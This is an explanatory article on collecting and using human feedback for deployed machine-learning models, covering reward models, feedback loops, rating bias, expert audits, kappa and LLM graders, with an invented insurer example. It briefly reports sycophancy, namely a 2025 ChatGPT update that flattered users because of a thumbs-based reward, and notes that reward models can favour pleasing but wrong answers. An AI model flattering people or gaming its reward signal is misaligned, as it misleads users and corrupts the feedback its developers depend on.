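# Human feedback in deployed machine learning systems: collecting it, using it and deciding what counts

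## What feedback into a deployed model is and who gives it

Feedback into a deployed machine learning model is information about the model's outputs that people give, or reveal by their behaviour, once the model is in use, and that its developers can use to change it. Examples include a thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply, a doctor's correction of a suggested diagnosis, and an engineer's note that a system fails on scanned documents. Developers need feedback because most testing before release happens in controlled settings that cannot reproduce ordinary use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, makes this case, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. The model may be a predictive model, which returns a category or a number (such as whether a claim is fraudulent), or a language model, which writes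 text.

### Labels, training and rewards

A model is a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. In the simplest case, each example has a label, which is the answer the model should give. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses the example of an email labelled "spam" or "not spam". The glossary distinguishes labels from ground truth, "the thing that actually happened", using the example of a model that predicts whether a first-year student will graduate within six years. The outcome may not be known for six years, and until then any label has to come from somebody's judgement. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who found that true labels for deployed systems are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", which is much of the reason developers rely on human reactions.

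Rao and colleagues define deployment as beginning when a system goes into "at least partial working operation", so a pilot with twenty users counts. A deployed model usually does not learn from corrections as people make them. The numbers inside it stay fixed until someone retrains it, which means running the training again with newer or corrected examples. Fine-tuning is a lighter operation in which developers take a model already trained on a vast general collection of text and train it further for a particular task. Google says this typically takes hundreds or thousands of examples.

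A label shows the model a right answer, while a reward signal only scores the answer the model produced. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This suits tasks such as drafting a letter, where many answers are acceptable and nobody wants to write out the ideal one. People cannot score every output during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would react and score the output accordingly. Because this score only estimates what a person would think of the answer, a wrong answer can score well if people would like it.

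The arithmetic from here on uses an invented example. An insurer gives its claims staff an assistant, built on a language model, that answers questions about policies and procedures. It gives 200,000 answers a month, of which 16,000 (8%) are wrong and 184,000 are right. A real insurer would not know the error rate to begin with, and one purpose of feedback is to find it out.

### From click logs to ratings

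Developers learned from users long before chatbots. Search engines and online shops kept click logs, records of which results people chose, and by the early 2000s researchers were using these logs to train search rankings. A click is a form of implicit feedback. PAIR, Google's research group on people and AI, defines implicit feedback as information about users' behaviour, preferences and needs gathered from their interactions with a product. Clicks require no extra effort from the user, but they are ambiguous because people tend to click on whatever is at the top of the page.

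Research on active learning took shape in the 1990s as a response to the cost of labeling data. An algorithm picks the examples about which the model is least certain and a person labels them, so that experts spend their limited time on the examples that should improve the model most.

With language models, ratings became part of training. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a process in which a model generates several outputs and human raters vote for the ones they prefer on stated criteria. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made the method widely known. Most raters in the early work were paid annotators. Developers have since trained models on ordinary users' reactions too, sometimes with bad results. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, OpenAI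 named a reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one cause.

### Two meanings of "feedback loop"

SE-ML's *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models*, one of 57 engineering practices in a catalogue, advises teams to "close the loop into training" by sending validated corrections back to the model. The European Union's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems that keep learning in use to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops. Following the catalogue's advice does not breach this requirement, because the advice concerns a feedback channel, an intended route by which people's reactions reach the developers, while the act concerns a self-reinforcing loop, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later takes in.

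Google's glossary also uses "feedback loop" for the self-reinforcing kind, though without requiring that anything be biased: a model that recommends films influences which films people watch, and what they watch influences the next model's recommendations. At the insurer, the assistant might wrongly tell staff that the policy excludes storm damage to fences, and staff might then reject the claims and write that reason in the file. If the insurer trains a new version on closed files a year later, the mistake becomes a training label recorded under an employee's name. The closed files only repeat the model's own error, whereas a claims handler who marked the original answer as wrong would have added information the model did not contain.

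A feedback channel can become a self-reinforcing loop because people react only to what the model showed them. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) calls this partial feedback and contrasts it with the case where developers have the true label and can grade any prediction the model might have made. Developers can't tell from a thumbs-up on one answer how the user would have reacted to another. If they train only on the answers that got a thumbs-up, the model gives more answers of that kind, and those answers get the next round of feedback.

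Google engineers gave an early warning about this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They borrowed the software term "technical debt", meaning the extra work later that results from moving fast now, and argued that machine learning systems build up debt that doesn't show in the code, because data shapes their behaviour. Feedback loops are one form of this debt. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might pick the products on a web page while another picks the reviews beside them, so improving either one changes what people click on in both. The systems can even have different owners, as in the paper's example of two investment companies, where a bug in one company's share-trading model can alter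 what the other's model buys. The engineers add that gradual loops are the hardest to detect, as when a team rarely updates its model.

They were writing about systems of 2015. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) finds their patterns still relevant to language models but notes that the list leaves out much of what surrounds a model today, such as document retrieval and prompt injection (instructions planted in text that the model reads). *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) goes further and rejects the debt metaphor itself, because a debt can be paid off, whereas loops follow from the fact that predictions act on the world they describe, the subject of research on performative prediction. For a team running a system, the two views are closer than they sound. The insurer can remove one loop by keeping the assistant's wording out of its training files, but an assistant that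 staff rely on will still affect their decisions.

### What users, domain experts and engineers can see

Users know what they were trying to do and whether the answer helped, which engineers cannot reliably recover from a log. But users don't always know whether the answer was correct. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a check of 50 chatbot exchanges in which 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a figure slightly off or an invented title attributed to a real author. Users did not always notice them, and in two cases a user chose the option with the most mistakes. One user who knew Italian comics well kept testing the model until it made something up, while another dismissed correct replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

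Users can miss problems other than factual errors. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had 94 American adults judge a language model's replies to posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. Two clinically trained raters had agreed on 30 instances in which a reply endorsed the poster's version of events or heightened the emotion. The lay raters, by majority vote, identified 18 of them (60%). They also found replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as replies in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies endorsed the poster's version more and offered fewer alternative perspectives. The 60% figure should not be generalized to all users, because there were only 30 instances and the raters were reading about other people's troubles. The study does show that replies can receive similar ratings even when they differ in a way that matters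 to a clinician.

Complaints therefore undercount errors, especially those that nobody spots. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collected users' own reports on their conversations, describes a user who asked for 25 sources and found only four of them useful, and notes that people who accept such an answer unchecked have nothing to report. Suppose the insurer's staff notice one wrong answer in four and, improbably, report every one they notice. The insurer receives 4,000 reports a month and estimates the error rate at 2%, while another 12,000 wrong answers go unreported and are used in claims.

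Domain experts can judge correctness, but they have time to check only a small share of cases. If a senior assessor needs three minutes to check an answer, checking all 200,000 would take 10,000 hours a month, the work of more than 60 people. With 25 hours to spare, she can check 500 and should expect to find about 40 of the 16,000 errors. Expert time also limits real projects. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. Eighteen paid experts produced a little over 130 sample dialogues, which the team found useful for evaluation but too few and too alike for fine-tuning.

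Expert judgement is also fallible. All ten experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) compared a system's answers with the scholarly papers the answers were about, but only one checked the citations without being prompted. The two trained raters in the study by Chi and colleagues agreed only loosely on endorsement (0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, experts tend to find fault where users do not. The experts who reviewed a health counselling system in *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026) thought well of it overall but were more critical than its users, and they made many remarks about unclear or condescending advice.

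Engineers can see every question and answer the system logs, the documents it looked up, and its crashes and slow replies. They can tell that the assistant's answers about flood claims became shorter after an update, but they may not be able to tell whether the shorter answers are wrong. After finding that the team's own criteria for good teaching advice were generic, the project manager told Szymanski and colleagues, "We are not experts in this domain." Engineers also cannot be sure from logs what a user wanted. Rao and colleagues note that even Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how people use its models, cannot definitively determine the intention behind a request.

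These roles depend more on a person's situation than on who the person is. A claims handler may be a qualified assessor, and so formally a domain expert, but she is a user when she has a customer on the phone. She reads the answer, finds it plausible and moves on. If she had the policy open and three minutes to spare, she might reject it.

### One turn of the cycle

A claims handler asks an assistant whether a policy covers a burst pipe in a house that has been empty for 40 days. The assistant says it does, but she knows the policy excludes such damage after 30 days, so she presses thumbs-down and types "empty over 30 days". The system has now collected explicit feedback. If she had only rephrased the question, the system could have logged that as implicit feedback.

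The system then stores a feedback record, which links her reaction to the question, the answer, the version of the model and the permissions that govern the use of her data. Without the version, an engineer who reads the complaint six weeks later cannot tell whether it concerns a model still in use. Someone then has to screen the complaint to establish whether it is genuine and correct, and whether others have made it too. In this case, an assessor confirms the 30-day rule. Other thumbs-downs will turn out to be objections to the policy rather than to the answer.

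Engineers look for the cause of an error before choosing a fix. If the assistant had looked up last year's policy, they replace the document and do no training. If it had the right text, and the engineers find in the logs that it misreads time limits in many kinds of policy, fine-tuning is worth trying. Assessors write correct answers to several hundred such questions, and the engineers train the model on them. The labels need checking before, during and after this work, because two assessors may disagree about when a house counts as empty, and one assessor may grow stricter between spring and autumn. To check whether the standard has changed, the assessors relabel a fixed set of old answers from time to time.

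The team tests the new version on questions it kept out of training, including kinds the old version already got right. A model trained to apply time limits may start applying them where there are none and reject valid claims. Sculley and colleagues call this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the new version passes, the insurer releases it, perhaps to one office first and with the old version ready to restore. Staff then react to different answers and write different notes in their claim files, and the next round of training may use both the reactions and the notes.

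## Collecting feedback from users

The insurer's staff seldom react to its assistant by giving a rating. A claims handler who gets a poor answer may rephrase her question, rewrite the letter the assistant drafted, or close the window and ring a colleague. A team deciding which reactions to collect has to weigh how many of each kind it will get, how clearly they point to a fault, how much they burden the user and how long they take to arrive.

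| Signal | Volume | Clarity | Burden on the user | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Low | Good or bad, with no reason | One click | Seconds |
| Stars | Low | A degree, but people use the scale differently | One click and more thought | Seconds |
| Reason list | Lower than thumbs | Sorts complaints, but only into kinds the team foresaw | A few clicks | Seconds |
| Free text | Lowest | Can name the fault and the right answer | Highest | A minute or so |
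| Edits to a draft | High where users work on the output | Exact about what changed, silent on why | None beyond the work itself | Minutes |
| Rephrasing | High in long conversations | Suggests a miss, or a new wish | None extra | Seconds to minutes |
| Abandonment | Very high | Poor, since success and failure look alike | None | Minutes |
| Later outcomes | Depends on what records exist | Strong on consequences, weak on causes | None | Weeks to years |

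Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, report that 0.5% to 5% of interactions in working systems get explicit feedback, citing an earlier publication of their own. User behaviour is far more plentiful but harder to interpret. A claims handler who leaves after one answer may have found what she needed or given up. If she deletes a paragraph from a letter the assistant drafted, the paragraph may have been wrong, or she may have cut it because she knows the customer. Later outcomes can arrive late and be hard to trace to the assistant. When an ombudsman overturns a rejected claim after eight months, the insurer learns that something went wrong, but by then it may have replaced the assistant twice, and the handler, not the assistant, made the decision.

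### Reactions inside a conversation

People who talk to a chatbot often complain in their next message instead of using a feedback button. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models, so many of its users are testing the models. WildChat is closer to everyday use, since it comes from a free chatbot whose users shared their logs in return for access. The researchers read 109 conversations and marked each user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and supplying the correction, or asking for something the answer left out. They call these messages implicit feedback, although a typed correction is deliberate.

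Users often complained and rarely gave praise. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. These rates don't apply to use in general, because all 34 WildChat conversations had a second message, which excludes people who left after one answer, and the LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback.

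Liu and colleagues found that few complaints were about refusals. They compared samples of answers that drew complaints, answers that drew praise and answers picked at random. Refusals made up less than 3% of every sample and were no more common among the answers that drew complaints than in the other two samples.

Praise was an unreliable sign of quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found examples of users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In WildChat, praised answers also tended to follow the best-written requests, so some of the praise probably marked good work on a hard task. To tell these cases apart, a team has to look at what the user asked for as well as count the praise.

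With 200,000 answers a month, the insurer would need a model to find the feedback. Liu and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In the fully marked conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models should do better, but a team still needs to mark some of its own conversations by hand to know how much feedback its detector misses. People also find the task hard. Two of the researchers reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback.

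Some complaints also reflect personal preference. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to classify complaints from real conversations. The model labeled only 47.9% as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A person reviewed 165 of these labels and agreed with 86%.

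The complaints that do apply generally are valuable because they describe the fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise 1,000 real answers that users had complained about. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% after reading it. The figures for a small model were 26% and 53%. Another model did the scoring, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on these answers (0.24), so the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers also planted errors in 2,000 answers, where the scoring model agreed with human checkers much more closely (0.81). The small model fixed 43% of these errors without a complaint and 78% with one.

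### Designing the request

A thumbs-down carries so little information that many products ask the user for details after it. In October 2026, Frik and colleagues at eBay and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley published a study of how well such requests work. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, eight of which had no feedback mechanism. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed the feedback tools of three products against 11 usability criteria. Finally, the researchers built a clickable prototype and interviewed 13 eBay users while they tried to report an imagined problem with it.

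All 13 participants in the study noticed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons when they sat below the AI's output, where people finish reading. They took longer to notice icons above the text, and some missed icons placed over an image. Icons were also harder to find if they appeared only when the user hovered over the answer or pressed and held it. Participants disagreed about whether they were rating the content just generated or the whole feature, so some of the votes a team attaches to an answer are about the feature.

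Participants mostly preferred thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the alternatives. One said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray", and some wondered how a flag beside the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down. Most liked having preset reasons and found a list of eight manageable. They also thought the company was more likely to act on a complaint it could route to the right people.

The wording of those reasons confused people. The eBay employees struggled to separate "irrelevant" from "inaccurate", while users took "unsafe" to mean physical danger. Most users doubted that they could pick more than one reason or assumed they couldn't. A team that ranks its problems by counting these choices is therefore partly measuring how people read the form. Frik and colleagues recommend six to eight reasons in plain words, with "Other" at the end, and a comment box that is available whichever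 reason a user picks.

The thumbs were poorly suited to reporting serious problems. Some participants whose scenario involved harmful output or a technical fault ignored them and searched the menus for a way to report the problem, especially if they thought the thumbs were only a vote. Others wanted to tell the chatbot itself. The researchers recommend adding a separate "Report a problem" path alongside the thumbs. The insurer would need one too, because a handler who sees another customer's medical details in an answer may well think a thumbs-down is the wrong response, and a team that monitors only the thumbs might not find out.

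The study is good evidence on whether people can find and understand a feedback form, but not on how many would use one, because the researchers asked participants to report a problem and paid them $50 for the session. All the participants were eBay users. eBay employs two of the four authors and funded the work of the other two.

Microsoft's published design patterns for collecting feedback differ in who starts the exchange. In one pattern, every output has a feedback control, and the user decides whether to use it. In the other, the system occasionally asks about outputs that the team has selected. Microsoft suggests the second pattern where a permanent control is impractical or where a team needs views on a particular feature or from a particular group. The team can rotate the requests among groups of users so that nobody gets too many. Microsoft warns that badly timed requests disrupt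 people's work and that a poor choice of outputs biases the results. It adds that users with moderate views may stay silent under either pattern, and it advises teams that find this bias to bring in other data.

The eBay study is about the first pattern, but the insurer probably wants both. Staff can use a permanent control to report problems that nobody thought to ask about. Occasionally asking them about a randomly chosen answer collects reactions to ordinary answers that they would not otherwise have rated.

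### When to ask, and what asking does to trust

The feedback a team gets depends partly on when it asks. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which people rated the more useful assistant lower. In the experiment, 297 American workers each wrote two business briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half of them used a version that made them set out the brief's goal, reader and structure before it drafted anything. For the second, everyone used the ordinary version.

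The planning version improved the first brief by 0.089 points on a four-point scale, as scored by a language model calibrated against human ratings. That improvement is small, though human raters who read 107 of the briefs found a larger one (0.44). Yet the people who had planned rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and found the work more demanding.

Their ratings weren't necessarily mistaken. People took 28 minutes on average with the planning version and 16 with the ordinary one, and someone who spends the extra time for a slightly better brief can reasonably call the tool less helpful. But a team that chose between the versions on ratings alone would discard the one that produced better work, perhaps without realizing it.

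People gave these ratings right after the first brief, when the effort was fresh in their minds and they had not seen anyone else's work. Kewenig and colleagues point out that the benefits of such a tool arrive only once the task is done, and are often visible only in comparison with what others produced. This is a reason to ask users twice, once right after the answer to learn about effort and confusion, and again when the claim closes to learn whether the answer proved correct.

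The experiment had no later rating, so the case for the second question is an inference. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) lends it some support. An assistant with a helpful record persuaded participants more, but only when they received feedback after each conversation. Persuasion isn't the same as a rating, but the result suggests that people judge an assistant's record better when they learn how its advice turned out.

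Criticism, like effort, may lower ratings. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) covers 38 sessions with a tool that reviews research papers, and users tended to rate the tool as less helpful the more critical they found it (a correlation of −0.29). With so few sessions, the correlation could be due to chance, and some of the criticism may have been nitpicking that deserved a low rating.

Giving feedback can also change what users think of the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly marked the human faces. The researchers had drawn the marks themselves, with errors in 18 of the photographs. Some participants corrected the marks and believed that the system learned from their corrections between rounds. The others only noted whether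 each photograph was marked correctly. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, as if it had learned from their corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting an error makes users more likely to remember it.

The effects were modest, and participants had to respond to every photograph. The experiment did not test an optional thumbs-down, which takes much less effort. Honeycutt and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it. The later eBay interviews weakly suggest an increase in trust. Participants said that a tool made specially for AI features gave them more confidence that the company paid attention to users. But Frik and colleagues had no comparison group, and people can believe that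 a company listens without believing that its model is accurate. Slightly lower trust might even be good for the insurer, whose staff overlook most of the assistant's errors.

### Estimating the error rate from ratings

Even a well-designed request leaves most answers unrated, and the rated ones are not typical. Suppose the insurer's staff give a thumbs-down to 3% of wrong answers and, because some mistakes look convincing, a thumbs-up to 0.5%. They also give a thumbs-up to 0.6% of right answers and a thumbs-down to 0.1%, perhaps because some of them dislike the policy rule.

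| | Answers | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 16,000 | 480 | 80 |
| Right | 184,000 | 184 | 1,104 |
| Total | 200,000 | 664 | 1,184 |

The insurer sees only the bottom row. In that row, 36% of the 1,848 ratings are negative, although only 8% of all the answers are wrong. This is selection bias, because whether an answer gets a rating depends on how good it is. Users are five times as likely to rate a wrong answer, positively or negatively, as a right one (3.5% against 0.7%).

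Of the 664 thumbs-down, 184 (28%) were on right answers. Staff seldom mark a right answer down, but there are so many right answers that the rare cases add up. Staff gave no thumbs-down to 15,520 wrong answers.

The insurer can't work out the error rate from the totals. Suppose 40,000 answers, or 20%, were wrong, and staff gave 1.2% of them a thumbs-down and 0.2% a thumbs-up. If staff also gave 0.115% of the right answers a thumbs-down and 0.69% a thumbs-up, the totals would again be 664 and 1,184. Ten times as many ratings would not help, because both explanations would still fit the totals.

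Ratings can still help detect a rise in errors. If errors doubled to 32,000 while people's rating habits stayed the same, the negative share would climb from 36% to 49%. But habits do change. If the insurer moves the thumbs to a more visible place, people with milder opinions may start to use them, and the negative share may fall even though the answers are no better.

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, propose a statistical correction. In one deployment they mention, the raw ratings implied that 34% of interactions were satisfactory, while a corrected estimate gave 83%. The usual approach is to sort interactions by topic and weight each topic by its share of use instead of its share of ratings. This stops topics with many ratings from dominating the average. But it assumes that people are equally likely to rate good and bad answers within a topic, which is not true at the insurer.

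Their test used about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when an answer was bad as when it was good. About 62% of the answers were good, but the raw ratings implied 26%, and the topic-based corrections gave 36% to 38%. Only a model that also started from assumptions about how people respond came close, with an estimate of 55% and a range of 38% to 72%.

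The model assumed that roughly 7% of good answers get a rating and that bad answers are about two and a half times as likely to get one. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that any team can get such figures from its own feedback channel, but the insurer could not. Its users are five times as likely to rate a wrong answer as a right one, but its totals show only 0.56 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, and the first figure can't be calculated from the second without knowing the error rate. The test was also lenient, because the simulated rating rates for good answers averaged 7%, the same figure the model assumed, and the simulated users never gave a good answer a thumbs-down.

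The missing number has to come from outside the ratings, for instance from the 500 answers that the senior assessor has time to check. If she picks them at random and finds 40 wrong, the insurer can estimate its error rate at 8%, give or take about 2.4 percentage points. Suppose she then checks 100 of the 664 thumbs-down and finds that 28 were for correct answers. That implies that staff marked down about 480 wrong answers, which is 3% of the estimated 16,000. The insurer can use this rough figure to interpret the monthly totals until it changes the form or the staff change their habits.

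## Getting judgements from domain experts and engineers

The insurer can use a random sample to measure how often its assistant is wrong, but most of the sampled answers are right. To find more errors for the engineers to fix, the senior assessor also has to check answers that look doubtful, and she needs to keep the two sets of results separate.

### Random audits and targeted review

Suppose she spends 400 of her 500 monthly checks on randomly chosen answers and finds 32 wrong, an error rate of 8%. The standard formula for the margin of error, which *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) also applies to agreement between graders, gives 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 5.3% and 10.7%, or roughly 11,000 to 21,000 wrong answers a month.

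Halving that margin would take four times as many checks, or 80 hours of her time. The monthly figure will also vary by chance. If she finds 11% wrong in next month's audit, the assistant may be no worse, because the difference between two audits of this size has a margin of about four points.

Random audits can easily miss rare errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Penda's clinicians use AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks their notes and decisions for mistakes. The company's quality team took 100 random cases from an early version and scored the advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not score the last because the notes had too little detail. The team found no harmful advice in the 99 cases it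 scored, but the true rate could still be nearly 3%, and Penda handles 400,000 visits a year.

The assessor's other 100 checks go to answers that are more likely to be wrong, or that would do more harm if they were. She might choose answers with a thumbs-down, answers that contradict what the assistant told someone else, and answers about very large claims. Thomson Reuters' *Chatbots for justice* similarly advises courts to sample responses periodically for human checks and to look harder at higher-risk conversations.

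If all 100 come from the thumbs-down pile, she should find about 72 wrong. Adding these to the random audit would give 104 errors in 500 answers, or 21%, far above the real rate. If she checked 300 random answers and 200 thumbs-down answers the next month, the combined figure would rise to 34% without any change in the assistant. The team can combine the samples only by weighting each by the share of all answers it represents, which is 0.3% for thumbs-down answers.

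Alaska's court system tested AVA, a chatbot that helps people deal with a dead relative's estate, on a targeted set of questions. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), the team began with 91 questions but found that reviewing the answers took too long. It cut the list to 16, mixing questions AVA had got wrong with complicated ones and common basic ones. A short list like this is good for checking known weak points after each change, but a pass rate on 16 chosen questions doesn't measure how often AVA misleads the public. To estimate that, the court would need a random sample of real conversations. It keeps transcripts, according to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page, and could draw the sample from those.

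### Ways of asking for a judgement

Right-or-wrong judgements are enough to estimate an error rate. Engineers who want to fix the errors need more detail, and the detail they get depends on how they ask for it.

| Format | What the assessor gives | What the team gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Scores on listed criteria, such as "mentions the 30-day limit" | Knows which criterion failed | Misses faults that nobody listed |
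| Correction | A rewritten answer | A training example or a model answer for tests | Slow to write |
| Pairwise choice | The better of two answers | A ranking of versions, or data for a reward model | Both answers may be wrong |
| Stated rule | "We don't cover burst pipes after 30 days empty" | Guidance for many cases at once | Experts forget exceptions |
| Written reason | An explanation of what is wrong | Clues to the cause | Somebody has to read and sort it |

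A stated rule covers a whole class of cases, while most of the other formats concern one answer at a time. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) uses this distinction to classify expert feedback.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise choices. The researchers gave 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. They had prompted one model to write at three levels of quality, so they knew which pieces were meant to be better. When the lawyers chose between two pieces, they picked the one from the higher level 67% of the time. When they scored pieces on a rubric, the higher-level piece came out ahead 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than guessing. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7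 minutes for a rubric score.

Part of this advantage may come from length, because the better pieces were usually longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which piece was longer in 300 more pairs and had lawyers judge them. From these judgements, they estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. A longer analysis may cover more of the law, so this association isn't necessarily bias.

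Pairwise choices would still not suit the insurer's audit. The assessor has to prefer one answer about a burst pipe even if both are wrong, so no number of choices will yield an error rate. With a rubric, the assessor can record that both answers left out the 30-day limit. Rubrics written by people can also be useful for training later. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), models trained with them did better on most benchmarks than models trained with rubrics written by another model.

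Written reasons can reveal a problem that scores don't show. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a clinician graded a language model's reviews of real patients' medicines. The system detected a problem in every patient who had one, but it got all the issues and remedies right in only 46.9% of patients. The clinician's judgements on the failures showed that the system usually had the relevant drug facts but applied them without regard to the patient's circumstances or how the health service works. An engineer who saw only the scores might have tried to fix the failures by adding more drug information.

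### When experts disagree

The insurer gives the same 100 answers, including many hard ones, to two assessors to find out how far it can rely on one assessor's verdict. Both call 70 answers right and 12 wrong. They disagree on the other 18, and each marks nine of those wrong. Their agreement rate is 0.82, but some of this agreement would occur by chance because each assessor calls most answers right.

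Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Each assessor called 79 answers right and 21 wrong. If their verdicts were independent, both would say "right" on 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.624 of the answers and "wrong" on 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.044, for a chance agreement of 0.668. Kappa divides their actual agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.82 − 0.668) ÷ (1 − 0.668) = 0.46.

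Kappa falls when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If the assessors had both called 81 answers right and only one wrong, and had split on 18 as before, their agreement would still be 0.82 but kappa would be zero. A team should therefore report the counts along with kappa.

For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers check chatbots' answers to medical questions, section by section. They then sent 834 doubtful sections to medical experts and, separately, to professional fact-checkers. Most were sections on which the first readers had disagreed or in which only a language model had flagged an error. Two medical experts judged 114 of these sections and agreed on 81% of them. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.05, because all but two of their agreements were that a section contained an error.

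The insurer has to decide how to count the 18 answers on which its assessors split. Of the 100 answers, 12% count as wrong if both assessors must object, and 30% if one objection is enough.

When two assessors disagree, a team could bring in a third and take a majority vote. This is quick and works well when mistakes are random, but it works badly when most people overlook the same error. In Cecil and Freedman's study, 1,741 of the sections that made factual claims each had several readers, who unanimously marked an error in only six. Medical experts later found errors in 703 of the 834 doubtful sections, and most of the first readers had passed these sections. A vote would often have overruled the one reader who was right. These figures don't give an overall error rate, because the researchers chose the 834 sections for suspected errors. The experts also saw other people's complaints before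 settling on a verdict, which may have swayed them.

In adjudication, a senior person decides the cases on which raters disagree. This costs more but can preserve a correct minority view. The adjudicator can also be wrong. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts and fact-checkers agreed with each other on only 73% of the sections.

A team can also keep every label, so that a disputed answer is recorded with one vote for "right" and one for "wrong". *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) supports this for subjective judgements, citing earlier research in which majority voting erased important differences between annotators. To tell whether a split is informative, the insurer can ask both assessors for their reasons. If one of them missed a clause and changes his mind when he sees it, the disagreement came from a mistake. If both read the same clause and still differ about whether a house that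 a neighbour visits weekly is "empty", the policy is ambiguous. The assistant should then pass such questions to a person, a need that a majority vote would have hidden. A split can also arise because an assessor's standard shifted as she worked through the answers.

Expert ratings can be useful for comparing groups even when experts often disagree about individual cases. In 2025 Penda gave a newer version of AI Consult to about half its clinicians, chosen at random, and 108 outside physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. About a quarter of the visits had two raters. Even after training, their kappa on whether a visit contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the type of error, so one physician's rating isn't enough to conclude that a particular visit contained an error. But the physicians didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their random mistakes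 would tend to obscure a difference between the groups rather than create one. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Language models as graders

A language model could grade all 200,000 of the insurer's answers. Developers call a model that grades answers a judge, and good evidence shows that judges can match experts on some tasks. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several models marked whether answers to 101 professional tasks met the criteria in a rubric. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.59, and the best models' average kappa with the experts was 0.60. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient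 Diagnosis* (2026), a group of models agreed with the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. However, the second panel scored only 30 cases, while the models scored 300.

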